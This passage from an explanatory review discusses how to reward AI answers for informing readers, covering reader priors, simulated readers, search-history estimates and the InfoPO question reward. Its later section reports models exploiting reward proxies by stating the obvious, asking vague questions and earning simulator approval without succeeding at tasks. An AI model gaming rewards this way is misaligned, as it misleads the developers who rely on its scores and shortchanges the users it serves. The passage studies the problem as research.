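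A person's level mattered more for mathematics than for the professional questions. Participants who compared strategies for mathematics rated how well the explanations fitted their level, and the average rose from 3.4 out of 10 for novices to 5.9 for advanced users. For the professional questions, the averages at all three levels were between 5.7 and 5.8.

However, people may not be good judges of how much an answer teaches them. Overall quality ratings correlated negatively with measured gains (−0.27), so people who rated their conversations highly tended to learn slightly less. This could be partly because advanced participants gave higher ratings and had less room to improve, but the correlation was also negative within the intermediate group (−0.36). Among novices, ratings of how well explanations fitted their level also correlated negatively with gains (−0.32).

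This also weakens the case for using the simulator to measure learning, since most of the human scores it matched were ratings, although it did match the human results on 75% of the comparisons of measured learning gains in mathematics. Training a model on users' ratings would be a greater concern, because the model might learn to give answers that feel well suited to the reader but teach them less.

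### When known information is still useful

KnowSim's simulated readers never forget a concept during a conversation, and they can't benefit from an explanation of something they already know well. Real readers, however, may have good reasons to want information they already know.

Confirmation can be very useful even when it is barely surprising. If a traveller is 95% sure of platform 2 and would have to wait an hour after going to the wrong platform, the expected loss is 5% of 60 minutes, or 3 minutes. A reliable answer of "Platform 2" removes that expected loss and takes only a second to read.

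People also forget what they know. A traveller may know that their ticket isn't valid on express trains but not think of it while running for one. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which describes a way to evaluate science news, allows for limited memory by having simulated readers write a short record of what they retained from an article, then answer questions from that record alone. Repeating an important point could raise an article's score on such a measure by making readers more likely to record it.

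Connecting material can also help without adding facts. When a writer replaces an unclear "it" with "the left ventricle", a reader who couldn't tell what "it" meant can now use the sentence. For that reader, the revised sentence would score higher on Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information.

Extra information can help a reader decide whether to believe an answer. In *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (2019), people saw the leading answers from a question-answering system and decided which, if any, was correct. They did better with more information, which helped them see whether an answer addressed the question and work out what an ambiguous phrase referred to.

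For example, a chatbot might write "Platform 2, according to today's departure board for the 10:15." If the detail about the board raises the traveller's confidence in the correct platform from 0.8 to 0.95, the gain on the truth is 0.25 bits. If the traveller is catching the 11:15, the same detail shows that the answer is about the wrong train.

### Answers that go beyond the question

People also give information that nobody asked for. For example, a customer might ask "Do you have iced tea?" at a café that has run out of it but has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" is a complete answer in Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, but most people would add something.

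Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, recruited 162 people to type replies in situations like this. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) reports that 52% of the replies mentioned only the best alternative, such as the iced coffee. Another 18% included a similar but less suitable option, such as the soda, 20% offered no alternative, 10% listed every option, and almost none suggested only the Chardonnay.

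A second experiment, with 130 participants, kept the options the same but changed why the person was asking. People tended to mention whichever option suited the new purpose, and only 3% listed every option. GPT-3, an early language model, listed every option in 42% of its replies when it had no example to follow, and in none after it saw one example of a good reply.

In *Relevant answers to polar questions*, Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of how people make these choices. In their model, the person answering uses Bayes' rule to infer why someone asked, then weighs how much each reply would help against the effort of giving it.

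Suppose that before the question, the barista thinks a customer is equally likely to want something like iced tea, any soft drink, or alcohol. These three kinds of customer ask for iced tea with probability 0.6, 0.15 and 0, respectively. After the question, the probabilities of the three kinds become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If an answer earns 1 point for including a suitable drink and loses 0.3 for each drink it suggests, mentioning only the iced coffee scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Adding the soda lowers the score to 0.4, and listing all three drinks lowers it to 0.1. Saying only "No" scores 0.

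To see whether people think this way, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) showed 50 participants replies that offered the best alternative and asked why those replies were reasonable. About 43% of the explanations mentioned the asker's goals or preferences, and another 20% mentioned features relevant to those goals. Only 21% relied on a general similarity between the options. The researchers describe this as mild support for their model.

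These results count against scoring an answer by its number of claims, since the full list has the most claims and people rarely gave it. But people may have kept their replies short because typing takes effort. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2023 study and note that participants couldn't copy and paste the options. The experiments also didn't measure whether the replies helped the person asking.

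The experiments varied the asker's purpose but not the asker's knowledge. The marginal view predicts that a regular customer who knows the menu would benefit only from the "No". An experiment could test this by telling participants which customers had already read the menu and checking whether participants still mentioned the iced coffee to those customers.

### Whether the marginal view could be proved wrong

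Defenders of the marginal view can reply that all of this content has marginal value. Confirmation increases the reader's confidence, connecting material improves comprehension, and the iced coffee meets a need the customer didn't mention. These are reasonable additions, because a person's position on a question includes more than the facts they know.

This reply could explain almost anything, so it doesn't predict which answers will help. If someone likes hearing that the station café serves coffee, a defender could claim that the remark met an unspoken need, and if they don't, the defender could call it padding.

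*Pregnant Questions* (2023) studied questions about maternal health. These questions often imply, through firm assumptions or only hints, beliefs that the asker doesn't state. Working out those beliefs requires information about the context, but a program that receives a single question has little to go on besides the question's wording.

One remedy is to decide what counts as improvement before seeing the answers. *KnowledgeGain* prepares comprehension questions in advance, checks that each is answerable and has only one correct answer, and measures readers' accuracy before and after reading. A paragraph that doesn't help readers answer the questions gets no credit, however much they enjoyed it. The method suits factual and inferential questions about an article's claims, and it depends on someone choosing good questions. A researcher could also account for confidence by asking readers how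 likely each answer is to be correct and scoring the probability they give to the correct one.

Once the measures are fixed, the marginal view makes testable predictions. Confirmation should help less when the reader is already more certain, and a second confirmation from the same source should help less than the first. Suggesting an alternative should help people who don't know about it more than people who do. To test the view directly, researchers could give both beginners and experts answers written for each level. If the fuller answer worked at least as well for both groups, after allowing for reading time, a rubric that ignored the reader would be enough.

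McNamara and colleagues' experiment suggests that the simplest version of the marginal view would fail at least some tests of this kind. Knowledgeable students understood more when the text left out connections they could make for themselves, which a measure that only adds up the value of each sentence can't account for. A defender could add that readers learn from the effort of filling gaps. That claim would be testable if the defender could predict which gaps would help which readers. A developer would need to know this before deciding which answer to reward, because a gap that helps one student may confuse another.

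## Whether a reward can know what the reader knows

A reward that takes account of the reader needs the reader's prior, but during training a program scores the answers, and most of them never reach a person. The developer therefore has to use a substitute for the reader.

### An average reader

When a reader's knowledge is unknown, a reward can instead use the average information gained by the people likely to ask. Suppose an answer settles ten separate yes-or-no questions. Half of its readers already know all ten facts, and the other half know none of them and think yes and no are equally likely each time. The informed readers gain 0 bits and the uninformed readers gain 10, so the average is 5 bits.

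A program could average the two groups' priors. Informed readers give the ten correct answers a combined probability of 1, and uninformed readers give them (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. The average is about 0.5, so the program scores the answer at about 1 bit. Averaging the gains instead gives 5 bits. That is the correct average, but neither score matches any reader's gain, because informed readers gain 0 bits and uninformed readers gain 10.

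A program might also represent the average reader as someone who knows five of the ten facts, and favour an answer that leaves those five out. Informed readers still learn nothing new from this answer, and uninformed readers miss half of what they need.

Averaging the gains avoids this mistake, but the result depends on the mix of readers. Suppose the effort of reading each fact cancels out 0.4 bits of gain. The full answer is then worth 6 bits to uninformed readers and −4 to informed ones. If the two groups are equal in size, the average is +1, and the developer should reward the full answer. If 70% of readers are informed, the average is −1, and the developer should reward a reply that skips the facts. Either way, one group gets an answer better suited to the other group.

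### A language model as the reader

RLP, InfoMem and InfoReasoner all take the prior from a language model, which can give a probability to any text. However, language models store far more knowledge than most people have. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A large model is likely to predict "Tupelo", but many readers have never heard where he was born or have forgotten. Suppose the model gives Tupelo a probability of 0.95 and a reader gives it 0.02. The reader gets 5.6 bits of surprisal from the name, but a reward that uses the model's prior credits only 0.07 bits.

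Models also remember what they have just read better than people do. According to Oh and Linzen, models predict the words of a repeated passage almost perfectly, while people do not. A reader model may therefore treat a reminder late in a long answer as redundant even when a person has forgotten the point.

People take longer to read words they don't expect, so researchers have used reading times to compare language models' predictions with people's expectations. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used data from 181 people who read 10 stories and 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In each family, surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is according to the model, predicted reading times less well as the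 models got larger. Larger models underestimated the time people spent on names, and increasingly underestimated the time they spent on nouns and adjectives. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models had memorised sequences from training text that people haven't seen.

Earlier studies had found the opposite, that models which predict text better also predict reading times better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) helps explain the conflict. For most of the models tested, the match with reading times improved over about the first two billion tokens of training and then got worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar pattern for brain scans.

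The most recent evidence is more mixed. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models with between 14 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the same text. For news reports, the two largest models predicted reading times less well than the mid-sized ones. Compared with surprisal from the smallest model, surprisal from the largest improved predictions of total reading time less than a third as much for encyclopedia-style passages, but more than twice as much for a detective novel. Larger models may therefore be worse stand-ins for readers only on some kinds of text.

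In the news and encyclopedia texts, reading times were predicted better when a model's surprisal stayed close to counts of short word sequences. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports the same for English. Such a model might predict reading times well without being a good stand-in for what a reader knows, because reading times measure surprise at words, while a reward needs the probability a reader gives to an answer.

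*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tests knowledge more directly by having 21 models answer exam questions as if they were a class of students. More than half of the questions were too easy to tell the models apart. The models also performed almost as well when told to act like weaker students. So a developer can't reliably make a model answer like a beginner just by asking it to.

Models can also lack knowledge that readers have. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares models with five French speakers on everyday French topics. On the topics where the models scored lowest, people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' accuracy stayed close to chance at every level. A reward that used these models as stand-ins for readers would score a fact that most French people know as highly as one that only experts know.

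Under Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, a developer could use a weaker reader model. Oh and Linzen recommend training models on about as much text as a person encounters. They estimate that an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, compared with up to 15 trillion words in the training text of a model like Llama 3. But training on less text would still produce one general reader, and people who have read the same amount know different things. At the other extreme, CORE's list of obvious statements assumes a reader who knows almost nothing about the subject.

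### An estimate for each person

A developer could instead estimate what each person knows from records of what they have read. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues tried this with the Google search histories of 316 adults in a German-language study (*Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, 2026). They collected the text of pages each person had visited, an average of 3.2 million tokens per person. Each participant also answered 36 general-knowledge questions with four options each.

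For each question, a program found the five most relevant passages in the person's collection and gave them to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The model's choice matched the person's answer 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The histories therefore seem to contain some information about what people know.

However, the model correctly predicted whether a person would answer a question correctly only 54% of the time. Participants answered 64% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been more accurate. The model was also badly overconfident. Its average penalty was as high as if it had given each person's actual answer a probability of 0.2%. A reward based on such confident probabilities would give far too much or far too little credit whenever the model was wrong about the reader.

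Larger models didn't solve the problem. Mistral-7B matched people's answers 60% of the time when given their histories and 61% of the time without them. Its higher score seems to come mostly from giving the correct answers, which people often chose too.

More data might help. Among the 30% of participants with the largest collections, predictions of who would answer correctly improved with the size of the collection. This relationship didn't appear across the whole sample, and the correlation doesn't show that these predictions beat the simple guess.

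Wigbels and colleagues point out that a search history records what someone has looked at, which differs from what they know. People look things up because they don't know them, and may not remember what they find. They also know things they have never searched for. Pages about the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, appeared often in the histories, while pages about mitosis, which people learn about at school, appeared much less often. Search histories are also sensitive, and the researchers haven't released the ones they used because someone might identify the participants.

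### Asking the reader

A chatbot can also ask a question, such as "Which train are you catching?" when a traveller wants to know the platform. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to ask useful questions by rewarding any turn whose feedback changes what the model does next. The feedback can be a person's reply or the result of a database search.

The program takes the model's actual next action and computes its probability twice, once with the real feedback and once with the words "No information found." in its place:

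reward = average over the tokens of the next action of [log p(token | conversation, feedback) − log p(token | conversation, placeholder)]

Suppose the traveller replies "The 10:15 to York", and the model then looks up that train. If the reply raises the probability of each token in the lookup from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward for the question is 2 bits.

On simulated customer-service tasks, turns that the researchers labelled good received an average reward of 0.380, and meaningless turns received 0.017. With natural logarithms, the feedback typically made each token of the next action about 46% more probable after a good turn and 2% more probable after a meaningless one. But "good" included any valid database request or message that didn't repeat an earlier one, while "meaningless" covered turns such as invalid requests and empty messages. The result shows that the reward can distinguish working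 steps from broken ones, which is easier than identifying the best question to ask.

The reward isn't enough by itself. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.455 over 13 test scores when training also rewarded completing the task, and 0.312 when it didn't. The best competing training method scored 0.410.

InfoPO measures what the model learns from the person, not how much its answers inform them. The question "Have you seen the departure board?" could reveal what the traveller already knows, but InfoPO rewards it only if the reply changes the model's next action. A developer would still need another reward for giving the right answer to someone who has seen the board.

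Asking also takes the reader's time, and people can't always say what they don't know. A traveller who hasn't heard about a delay won't think to mention it. In training, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, so asking didn't reveal what a real reader knew.

### Letting the reader choose

Another approach is to write several versions of an answer and let the reader pick one. Panigrahi and August (*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, 2026) gave 16 people, mostly researchers or people with a science or engineering background, a chatbot with a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen of them liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct.

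The researchers then asked models to answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, information as the number of separate facts, and length in characters. The table shows how often each measure rose at every step from the lowest level to the highest.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
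|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning before it answers | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

This is a strict test, since five different values in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 tries. The models did better than chance on each separate measure, but length was the only one they changed reliably. When the levels ranged from a child to an expert, the best result for jargon rose to 80%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

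With a slider, nobody has to estimate the reader's prior, but one scale can't describe what a person knows. A traveller who knows the platform but not the delay needs a different fact, not a simpler or more complex answer. The study asked people whether they liked the slider but didn't test what they learned. In the KnowSim conversations, people's ratings were a poor indicator of how much they learned.

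### Answers that suit the reader model and not the person

In training, a model can exploit any of these substitutes. Suppose the reader model has information about the station's layout. The answer "It's the platform next to the café" raises the reader model's probability for platform 2 from 1/4 to 1, so the reward is the full 2 bits. Someone who doesn't know the station learns nothing from this answer, but the model being trained gets no extra reward for naming the platform.

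If the reader model underestimates what the reader knows, the model being trained can earn reward by stating the obvious. For example, someone who learned about railways from a parent might never have searched for them, so an estimate based on their search history could treat them as a beginner. The reward would then favour telling them things they have known since childhood. With a slider for expertise, a developer who rewarded answers at higher levels for more jargon, facts and length would encourage padding in the versions meant for experts.

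Kong and colleagues checked whether a model could exploit InfoPO by asking vague questions like "Could you tell me more?", which can draw out long replies. Their full method gives the information reward less weight when the model's attempts at a task vary in success. With this adjustment, 59% of the highest-reward turns were questions about a specific missing detail and 12% were vague questions. Without it, the shares were 32% and 31%, vague questions received higher rewards on average than specific ones, and conversations grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

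Simulated users bring similar risks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a model's reward rose during training with a simulated user while its real ability to do the tasks fell. More varied behaviour from the simulator reduced the problem. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), simulators may agree with a model's mistakes, so the model can learn to gain approval without succeeding at the task.

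Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that they are wordier, more polite and quicker to volunteer details than real customers. Only 1.0% of one simulator's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. A model that trains with such users gets little practice at working out what a person has left unsaid.

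Better simulators may help. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one trained partly on human conversations. Models that practised with it did better than models that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested on each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. This suggests that the models hadn't just learned the quirks of one simulator, but the simulated test users may share faults that people don't have.

### Whether a crude score beats a poor estimate

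Defenders of global measures can argue that a crude score a program computes reliably is better than a theoretically correct one it estimates badly. In the search-history study, for example, the same guess for everyone was more accurate than the individual predictions.

An estimate of what the reader knows can also do harm even when it is usually right. Suppose 70% of readers are beginners who need a full answer and 30% are experts who prefer a short one. A beginner who gets a short answer loses 3 points, and an expert who gets a full answer loses 1 point. If everyone gets the full answer, the average loss is 0.3 points per reader. If a program identifies both kinds of reader correctly 80% of the time and matches the answer to its guess, the average loss is 0.48 points. The program has to be right more than 87.5% of the time to do better than giving everyone the full answer.

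A defender of the marginal view can reply that, with these penalties, the program should give a short answer only when the probability that the reader is an expert is above 75%. If the program's probabilities are accurate, this rule can't do worse on average than always giving the full answer. But the search-history model didn't provide accurate probabilities.

This is a good argument for giving everyone the same answer when a developer knows little about the readers, but a weaker one for counting claims. Someone still has to decide what the full answer should contain, and a claim count would reward adding the café's opening date. A rubric, which is also the same for every reader, doesn't reward this. A score that a program computes reliably can still reward bad answers, as Chen and colleagues found when their model answered a question about an immigration attorney with general facts about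 immigration law.

An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same questions with the same amount of computation, but with a different reward for each copy. The rewards could be a claim count, a rubric, information gain for a general reader model, and information gain for an estimate of each reader. People with different levels of knowledge would then read the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would test the readers before and after, using questions fixed in advance, and record their reading time.

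If both beginners and experts learned more in the same reading time with the individual estimates, that would support the marginal view. If the rubric did as well as the estimates for both groups, modelling the reader would add work for no benefit. The claim count would justify ignoring the question only if it did as well as the rubric.

Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment separately. Wang and colleagues compared a rubric with a reward that counts supported sentences, but used language models to score the results. Lee and colleagues tested people before and after conversations, but compared existing chatbots and instructions rather than models trained on different rewards. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes closer, and describes itself as the first systematic study of how the simulator used in training affects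 a model's ability to work with people. But it compares simulators with one another, so it doesn't show whether training with any of them produces more informative answers than training with a rubric or a claim count.
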